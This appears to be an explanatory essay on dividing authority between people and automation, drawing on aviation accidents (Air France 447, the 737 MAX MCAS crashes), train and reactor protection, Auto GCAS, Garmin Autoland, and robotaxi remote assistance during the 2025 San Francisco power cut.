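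One of the two copilots said almost immediately that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilots never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

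This was a fast takeover by the usual measure, because the pilots noticed the disconnection at once and acted within seconds. But judgement, the step between noticing and acting, failed. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigators, the pilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled, even in the four minutes that followed.

The instruments made this step unusually hard. The pilots lost their airspeed readings just as they had to start flying by hand. The readings came back within about a minute, but by then the crew had little reason to trust them. Later the aircraft flew so slowly, with its nose so high, that the computers rejected the measurements and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing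 the stall.

The aircraft had been flying safely in level flight, and it would probably have stayed level if the pilots had kept its pitch and thrust roughly the same. Other crews had kept control after losing their airspeed readings at cruising altitude, so a sudden handover to the pilots doesn't have to end in disaster. But the BEA found that these copilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The autopilot normally flew the aircraft there, so they had few chances to learn.

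### Lost skill and a feel for the plant

Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. An experienced operator who changes a process by hand makes few adjustments and brings it smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may have become an inexperienced one.

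In the tank, for example, a change in coolant flow takes 20 minutes to take full effect. An operator who has lost her feel for this delay might open the valve, see little change after five minutes and open it further. Half an hour later the liquid is too cold, so she closes the valve too far. By now she can't easily tell whether the temperature is swinging because of a fault or her own corrections. Bainbridge pointed out that people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, and so need more skill than normal.

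Knowledge fades as well as skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing today. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they took over, to get a feel for it. They were building up predictions and decisions that would help them later, which current readings alone would not give them. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this, and at first acts on very little information.

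Chemical plant operators needed 15 minutes to take over at a shift change, even though the handover was planned, both sides were professionals, and the process was normally still under control. It is odd that a driver interrupted while reading a book, without those advantages, gets 10 seconds. The 15 minutes isn't a standard for cars, since a motorway is simpler than a chemical plant and most drivers already know how cars behave.

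Bainbridge's solutions depend on how soon someone or something must respond to a failure. If shutting the process down is cheap and simple, it should be done automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, a well-practised response may give the operator time to think. To keep up their skill, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. They can learn how a process behaves on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions.

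Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise. Managers who bought the automation to save money on operators may find this hard to accept. Bainbridge also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

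### Drivers on automatic trains

European railways now face the same question as they introduce GoA2, in which the train drives itself between stations while a driver stays in the cab. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would change for drivers, based partly on a Swedish line. The driver has to take over at the edge of a zone where automatic operation isn't available, or after a system failure. If the driver does nothing, the train applies its emergency brakes. This is a better minimal-risk manoeuvre than a car has, because the signalling system keeps other trains away from a stationary one.

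The report, part of the EU programme Europe's Rail, also covers a Dutch simulation with 7 train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes and handle incidents) and 6 network controllers (who reschedule or cancel trains). Each team worked through delays and disruptions, first with today's trains and then with every train at GoA2.

When asked afterwards about the risks of GoA2, drivers mentioned boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill, much as Bainbridge would have expected. These were opinions, not measurements, and each driver spent only about an hour with the automatic train, which is far too short for a skill to fade. The drivers also worked as test drivers and had tried GoA2 before. Technical limits prevented the researchers from simulating an emergency, so the study doesn't show how quickly or how well a bored driver would take over.

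When trains ran late, average workload in the control room rose on a seven-point scale from 2.8 to 3.6 for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers, but it hardly changed for drivers. The increase was partly because network controllers had to replan delayed trains in the system, whereas today traffic controllers deal with such delays locally. Familiarity probably doesn't explain it, because the teams already knew the scenarios when they met the automatic trains and said that this made the scenarios easier. Unfamiliar software and technical faults may have contributed, though. In the scenario with larger disruptions, the difference in workload was too small to be statistically reliable.

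Some of the drivers also asked for more information about what the automation was about to do, such as when it would start braking. They expected to remain responsible for the train and thought they might be blamed for the automation's errors. A driver who knows when braking should start can take over as soon as it fails to, whereas one who sees only the train's speed has to wait until the train is clearly going too fast, when much of the time available for taking over has passed.

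## Emergencies in which the machine acts first

Some emergencies happen too fast for a person to take control. Bainbridge thought that a failure which develops within a few seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever investment that takes. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

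Even when there is no time to ask a person, a machine should act on its own only if two other conditions hold. Its designers must be able to describe the danger in advance, because nobody will be there to point out that a case is different. By the expected-cost rule, a false action must also do little harm compared with a miss, after allowing for how rare real emergencies are. Automatic braking at a red railway signal meets all these conditions. The signal is unambiguous, and a needless stop usually delays the train by a few minutes.

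### A warning or the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare two cars that detect when the vehicle ahead slows sharply. One warns its driver to brake, and the other brakes by itself. For the warning to prevent a crash, three things have to go right:

chance of prevention = chance of detecting the danger × chance of noticing that the driver has not braked × chance that the driver then brakes in time

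A collision warning prevents a crash only if the system detects the hazard, the system correctly judges that braking is needed, and the driver brakes in time. Automatic braking removes the dependence on the driver. If the chances of success at the three steps are 95, 99 and 70 per cent (invented figures), the warning prevents 66 per cent of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

A car that warns its driver and a car that brakes by itself are wrong equally often if they use the same evidence, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver, while a sudden stop on a clear road may cause a collision from behind. However, an automatic braking system can wait longer for good evidence. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can slow by 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a warning 55 metres away. The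 automatic system can use the extra 30 metres to check whether the obstacle is real, and the driver may brake in the meantime.

### The rejected take-off

The choice between person and machine can change within a few seconds. An airliner taking off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on its weight, the weather and the runway length. If an engine fails, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, but above that speed should take off on the remaining power and come back to land.

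According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and start to slow down. Suppose an aircraft is moving at 72 metres a second (140 knots) and still accelerating at 1 metre per second squared on its remaining engine. In two seconds it travels 146 metres. If its brakes then slow it by 3 metres per second squared, the extra speed adds another 49 metres to the stop, so the delay uses nearly 200 metres of runway.

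The alert may also be false, or the problem may be a burst tyre or a bird strike that resembles an engine failure. OGHFA, a guide to human factors for aircraft operators, describes an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs in which the aircraft ran off the runway. In some, the crew had doubted whether the aircraft could fly. Training has helped only partly. Code7700 (2019) cites a Dutch study that found the rate of accidents and serious incidents in high-speed rejected take-offs had fallen by 24 per cent since an industry training effort in 1993, but was still too high.

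Inagaki built a probability model of the decision with these variables:

- the aircraft's speed in relation to V1
- the chance that the alert is false
- the chance that the pilot understands the situation, misunderstands it or can't decide
- the costs of a wrong or late decision, which vary with the situation

He then calculated the expected loss after an alert under different divisions of authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the best choice depends on the situation. His original paper concluded that the decision should "neither be fully automated nor be left always to the pilot", as Inagaki put it in 2000.

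A much simpler version with invented figures shows why the answer changes. Suppose nine alerts in ten are real. The computer would stop the aircraft at every alert. The pilot would recognise half the false alerts and rightly carry on, but would hesitate and stop late in 5 per cent of real failures. Far below V1, the harm from a needless stop is 2 and the harm from a late stop is 1. Just below V1, the harm from a needless stop is 20, because hard braking at high speed is risky, and the harm from a late stop is 500, because the aircraft may leave the runway.

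| Who decides | Expected loss far below V1 | Expected loss just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.145 | 23.5 |
| Computer | 0.2 | 2 |

At low speed the pilot does better than the computer by avoiding some needless stops. Near V1 nearly all the pilot's expected loss comes from hesitation. A pilot who never hesitated would have an expected loss of 1 there and would again beat the computer, but hesitating over one real failure in 450 would remove that advantage. So the result depends heavily on the probability of hesitation, which is hard to measure.

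A better display might reduce hesitation. The usual message, "Engine failure", means stop before V1 but go after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in a 1999 experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority passed between person and computer. Designers already limit what pilots hear at this stage. In one arrangement Inagaki describes, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after V1.

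### Must a person have the final say?

Inagaki objects to the common principle of "human-centred" design that a person must always have final authority over automation, because people tend to need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. He quotes William Rouse, an early researcher in this area, who argued in 1988 that a person with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

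The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, tired people were less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them. Another suggested that the computer should start the automation when workload changes suddenly. But in a third, people managed their resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves, and a fourth found a slight disadvantage when the computer decided. Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated a reactor emergency procedure under several arrangements, including one that required the operator's approval. The procedure took the least time when the operator had a limited period to veto each action, and the operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards.

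Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb or descend but does not fly the manoeuvre. Two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, recounts that one crew descended as TCAS instructed, while the other also descended although its TCAS instructed it to climb. An air traffic controller had told the second crew to descend. An automatic climb would probably have saved both aircraft, but so might a clear rule that TCAS takes priority over the controller.

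A machine can also act to support what the pilot is evidently trying to do. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, climbed hard after a terrain warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag. Inagaki believes that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. He finds it hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes automatically would rarely go against the pilot's intentions.

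His best argument against his own position is that if a computer that can take authority sometimes fails, people have to watch it constantly in addition to their other work. The law is another obstacle. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's concern about a gap between authority and responsibility in US aviation rules, and Inagaki and Sheridan think it may be unwise to blame a person who had almost no time to act.

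### Stopping trains and reactors

Working systems that act first tend to have a narrow job:

| System | Senses | Decides | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Signals and the train's speed | Whether the train has passed a red signal or is going too fast | Brakes |
| Reactor trip | Neutrons, and coolant temperature, pressure and flow | Whether enough sensors are past a limit | Drops the control rods |
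| Process shutdown | Temperature, pressure or level | The same | Closes valves or stops pumps |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Position, flight path and stored terrain | Whether the last chance to pull up is near | Rolls upright and climbs |
| Emergency autoland | Cabin pressure, pilot activity or a button | Whether to take over, and where to land | Flies, makes radio calls and lands |

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System uses transmitters between the rails. A train that passes over the transmitter at a red signal brakes automatically. Another pair of transmitters, placed before the signal, is used to stop trains that approach too fast. The first starts a timer on the train, and the train brakes if it reaches the other before about a second has passed. If the two are 30 metres apart, the speed limit is therefore roughly 30 metres a second. The equipment works without information about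 why the signal is red.

A reactor's protection system usually has several separate sensors for each measurement, often four, and acts when the readings from two of them pass a limit. It cuts the power to the devices that hold up the control rods, which fall into the reactor within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. The rods also fall if those devices lose power for any other reason, so many faults in the system cause an unnecessary shutdown rather than prevent a necessary one. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive because a large plant may lose a day's production, but it costs much less than a damaged reactor.

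Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, which is a useful backup but can hide a fault in the automatic system. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, the breakers that should have released the rods did not open automatically. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in July that an operator had also tripped the reactor on 22 February, almost at the same moment as the automatic signal. The breakers had failed then as well, but nobody had noticed because the reactor had stopped.

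### Half an hour without an operator

After the rods drop, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so dropping them doesn't by itself make a reactor safe. Just after a trip, this heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. Something has to keep cooling the fuel while the operators find out what has happened.

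Many nuclear rules require a grace period after an accident begins, during which the plant must stay safe without any action by its staff. German standards set it at 30 minutes. Engineers identify everything that must happen in the first half hour of each accident the plant has to withstand, such as starting emergency pumps or closing a leaking pipe. They then automate those actions or provide enough water that the actions can wait. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours without operator action, largely through gravity and natural circulation. Operators may still act during the grace period, but designers may not assume that they will.

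### A second controller for the tank

Process plants use similar protection, called a safety instrumented system. The tank could have a second thermometer and a second supply valve, so that the system doesn't depend on the ones the ordinary controller uses. Separate electronics would close the second valve at 90 °C to stop the supply of ingredients, and a spring would close it if the power failed.

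Engineers often install several sensors and combine their readings by vote. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of dangerous temperatures and gives a false high reading in 1 per cent of checks, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

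With three sensors, a majority vote can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies, but if the same technician has set all three thermometers two degrees low, the vote will not correct the error.

A shutdown system also has to work on the rare occasions when it is needed. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England, so operators saw a steady level. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but staff did not know that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and they had not fitted one. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. British regulators described both faults in a 2011 report. Like the seized backup pump, the disabled switch would have shown up only in a proper test.

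### The F-16's last-second climb

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn or become so absorbed in a task that they fly into the ground. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts whether the aircraft could still recover. According to Inagaki, it first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't do so aggressively. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

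Waiting for the pilot's consent would achieve little. The military website Fighter Sweep describes a student whose aircraft Auto GCAS recovered at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The whole event took just under 30 seconds, and the site estimates that such a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the system saved a foreign trainee after he lost consciousness.

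The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy enough when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The paper also predicts that Auto GCAS could prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground.

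Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure in tests before it entered service. By the rule of three, the failure rate in such conditions is probably below about 1 in 560. This shows that the manoeuvre works, but not how often the system would interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose. To keep such interruptions rare, its developers made it wait until the last moment, by which time a pilot aware of the ground would normally have pulled up.

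### The first emergency autoland

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed Autoland mainly for small aircraft whose only pilot might collapse. It is the nearest equivalent in aviation to a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but it has to find a runway because an aircraft can't stop in flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can start automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated.

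The first complete emergency use of Autoland came on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland took over, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely.

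Along the way it wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio. The operator said that both pilots were conscious and had deliberately left the system on while they monitored it. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the loss of pressure. The operator also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" function, which meant that pilots could switch Autoland off but would then have to do everything themselves. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Controllers therefore had only the system's messages about the emergency, which gave the correct runway but misreported the crew's condition. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma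 City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need a pressurised cabin.

More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real emergency activation. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, so trust in Autoland has to come mostly from its design and testing. The Colorado flight also had two pilots who could have taken over, whereas Autoland is mainly meant to land an aircraft when nobody on board can.

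### How MCAS turned a false reading into a crash

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the wings are close to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. A vane on the fuselage measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

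On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high from the start of the flight. According to the 2019 report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the automated flight-control system MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. After he handed the controls to the first officer, the corrections became too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

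MCAS acted quickly on a danger that Boeing had defined in advance, much as Auto GCAS does, but the costs were the other way round. If MCAS failed to act near a stall, pilots would have an aircraft that handled less well than it should. If it acted falsely at low altitude, they could lose the aircraft. Boeing's design also broke four conditions that make automatic protection tolerable. In November 2020 the FAA approved changes to each of them:

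| Condition | MCAS in 2018 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensing | It used one vane, although the aircraft had two | It compares both vanes and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Bounded authority | It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly | It acts once for each high reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back |
| Visible action | Pilots' manuals did not explain it, and a warning that the vanes disagreed did not work on most aircraft | Manuals and training cover it, and the warning works on every aircraft |
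| Easy override | Pulling back on the control column did not stop it | Pulling back is enough to keep control |

With only two vanes, the new software can't determine which one is wrong when they disagree. It can stop using MCAS, because the aircraft flies safely without it. Disabling a reactor's protection is harder to justify, which is one reason to pay for more sensors there.

Pilots did have some signs that MCAS was acting, and they could override it. Wheels beside their knees turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but this also happens in normal flight. Pilots could press a trim switch to reverse the movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They could also cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted movement, but had not tested this with the other alerts that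 a faulty vane would set off. On both fatal flights, one of these alerts shook the control column to warn of a stall that was not happening.

The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the previous evening had the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. Their fault report did not mention cutting the power. The next crew had little reason to suspect an aircraft that had arrived safely. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

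### Switching off protection that was right

MCAS is a strong argument for giving people a working override. A person may know that a sensor has failed or that the danger isn't real, and designers can't foresee every false reading. But people also cancel protection they need. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps automatically started forcing water into the reactor about two minutes into the accident. The operators soon stopped one pump and cut back the other, because a gauge led them to believe the system held too much water. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps on. The grace period would not have prevented this, because the operators' mistake was doing far too much.

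Crews may also switch off protection because it is inconvenient. On 7 March 2015 a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett, England, and stopped across a junction that an express had cleared less than a minute earlier. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the train had begun to brake automatically before it reached the signal, because the driver had not acknowledged a warning in time. The crew had cancelled the braking by opening a valve, which also disabled the equipment that should have stopped the train at the red signal.

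Whether an override helps depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the machine acts 1,000 times and is right 990 times. People cancel 9 of its 10 false actions, but also 5 per cent of the correct ones, which is about 50. The override is worth having only if a false action does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as cancelling a correct one. On a railway, where a false action is a needless stop, the override clearly isn't worth having. With MCAS, the false action was deadly, so pilots needed an easy way to stop it.

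Inagaki and Sheridan describe a compromise for cars called soft protection. If a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Under hard protection, the car does not respond to the steering wheel for a while. Hard protection prevents more accidents, but drivers in simulator experiments did not fully accept it, even though the computer never made a mistake. They did accept automatic braking when they had failed to brake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may welcome a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resist being stopped from doing what they want.

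Soft protection relies on the person at the controls feeling the resistance and reconsidering, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. It also suits a steering wheel better than a pump. After Three Mile Island, US regulators told operators to leave the emergency pumps running until specific measurements justified stopping them, such as a coolant temperature at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer just because a gauge seemed to show too much water.

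## One supervisor for many vehicles

Nobody holds the steering wheel in a driverless taxi, so stiffening it can't warn anyone. Driverless taxis use remote assistance instead. When the software can't resolve a situation, the car sends a request to an office that may be thousands of miles away, where someone looks at its camera images and helps. One person can help many cars because each needs help only occasionally, but that person usually sees a car only after it sends a request.

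### The car decides when to ask

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies to find out how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff respond to requests from a lorry, for example at an unusual road closure. Waymo wrote that its agents "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". When a car sends a request, any free agent with the right training answers it, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another car.

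Having cars request help spares staff the long, uneventful watches on which Mackworth's subjects did badly. But each car must then detect its own difficulties. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, as some of Waymo's cars did on freeways, nothing triggers a request.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations a day that it can't handle properly, and detects 990 of them. If the staff answer all 990 requests correctly, their records show no errors, even though the cars mishandled the other ten situations without anybody in the office seeing. Hiring more staff would not help with those ten. Setting the cars to request help more readily might, but as with any alarm, it would also produce more needless requests. Waymo evidently accepts many of these, since its letter says that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests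 themselves before an agent answers.

### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies say their staff only advise. For example, an agent may suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car then checks that path against its own sensor data. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

This check catches some bad advice but not all of it. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors can detect the cyclist. But when it requests help with a question its software can't settle, it has little basis for recognizing a wrong answer.

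Tesla's staff can also drive the car remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can't drive it faster than 10.

The low limit makes sense because a remote driver sees delayed video. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and nearly 9 metres at 65. Delay matters much less when the remote worker only gives advice, because the car keeps controlling its own speed and steering while it waits.

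Even so, remote operators have crashed. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one drove a Tesla off a dead-end street in Houston, onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. This was Tesla's third reported crash by a remote operator, after others in July 2025 and January 2026. It was the first for which Tesla entered "remote" in the driver field of the federal form, so a search of that field would have missed the earlier two.

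A collision at 2 miles an hour is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the speed limit helps keep collisions that slow. But three crashes are hard to judge without knowing how often Tesla's staff drive the cars remotely. Three crashes in 30 remote drives would be alarming, while three in 30,000 might not be, and Tesla's letter doesn't include the number of remote drives.

Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

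### How many cars can one person cover?

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure for people who control several robots. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without help, and interaction time is how long each episode of help takes. The number of robots that one person can serve, the fan-out, is then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

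If a driverless car needs one minute of help every two hours, its neglect time is 119 minutes and the fan-out is (119 + 1) ÷ 1 = 120 cars. A person who covers 40 such cars gets 20 requests an hour and is busy for a third of the time.

The formula gives an upper limit, which is a poor target for staffing. It assumes that the cars take turns, whereas real requests sometimes come together. If they come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives these average waits before help begins:

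| Cars per person | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 40 | Half a minute |
| 90 | Two and a half minutes |
| 108 | Five minutes |
| 120 | Eight minutes |

A company can shorten the waits by pooling its staff. If 70 people share all the cars, at 108 cars per person, the average wait drops from five minutes to a few seconds, because extra requests from some cars are usually offset by fewer from others.

Pooling works only if the cars get into difficulty independently. If something affected all 40 cars at once, so that each asked for help every ten minutes, the neglect time would fall to 9 minutes and the fan-out to 10. The cars would make four requests a minute, but their one assistant can answer only one, so the queue would grow by three every minute for as long as requests kept arriving at that rate.

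In a real fleet the queue stops growing, but only because a car that is already waiting doesn't request help again. The assistant helps one car a minute, so each of the 40 cars gets a turn every 40 minutes. In that time, each car drives for 9 minutes, gets help for one and waits for 30. At any moment about 30 of the 40 cars are standing still, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Someone who watches only the cars would see little of this beforehand. A pool of 70 staff could go from being busy a third of the time to nine-tenths of the time, and the average wait would still be only a few seconds. Their spare time is like the unused travel of the tank's valve, which can run low while the temperature stays at 80 °C.

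### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

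The city's transport agency set out the consequences for the state regulator. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo had disclosed:

- 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions.
- In 96 per cent of these cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

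Some later accounts, including those by Walford and by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistake the 1,593 stops for 1,593 cars. Each car averaged about two such stops. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

Waymo did not publish how long its stationary cars stood in the road, which matters to the drivers stuck behind them. City records cover only a few cases. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which reached its destination 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Firefighters had to move a third car at the substation before they could get on with their other work. A city bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

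Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the staff who answered requests from the cars and the staff who took calls from people trying to get the cars moved.

During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

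Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That seems mostly right, since stopping to request confirmation is safe for a single car. But the rule for when to request it was also part of the design. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fan-out formula implies that success in a small outage is weak evidence about a large one, because serious problems don't appear until the staff run out of time.

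The formula leaves out two further problems. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, on which remote assistance depends, so the same event can increase the need for help and make it harder to give. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, notes that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

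A company that faces a queue like this can add staff, take cars off the road or make the cars request help less often. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation, and told its cars to pull over. But city records show that reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so the suspension took time to work. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. That could help if Zoox acts before many cars are stuck.

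Waymo's main change was to make its cars request human checks less often. It began giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This lengthens the neglect time and is probably sensible for dark traffic lights, where the rule is simple. But a person now checks fewer of the cars' decisions, so a car that wrongly identifies a junction as clear may go ahead where it would previously have requested a check.

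### What the companies would and would not say

The letters to Markey, and his office's follow-up questions, produced the fullest public account so far of who does this work:

| Company | Where the staff are | One-way delay (milliseconds) | What the staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre |
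| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Suggest or approve a path |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Give limited guidance |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Advise, send simple commands or drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Advise |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Suggest a path |

Working conditions vary as well. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

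Markey's office was especially critical of Waymo, the only one of the seven with staff abroad. About half its agents are in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in the local road rules and that a team in the United States handles collisions and other complicated events. The complaint about licences has some merit, because an agent who misreads an American road sign or school bus may give the car a wrong answer. The complaint about delay seems weaker, because answers from the Philippines take only a tenth of a second longer to arrive, which matters little to a stationary car. The problem in San Francisco was a queue that lasted many minutes.

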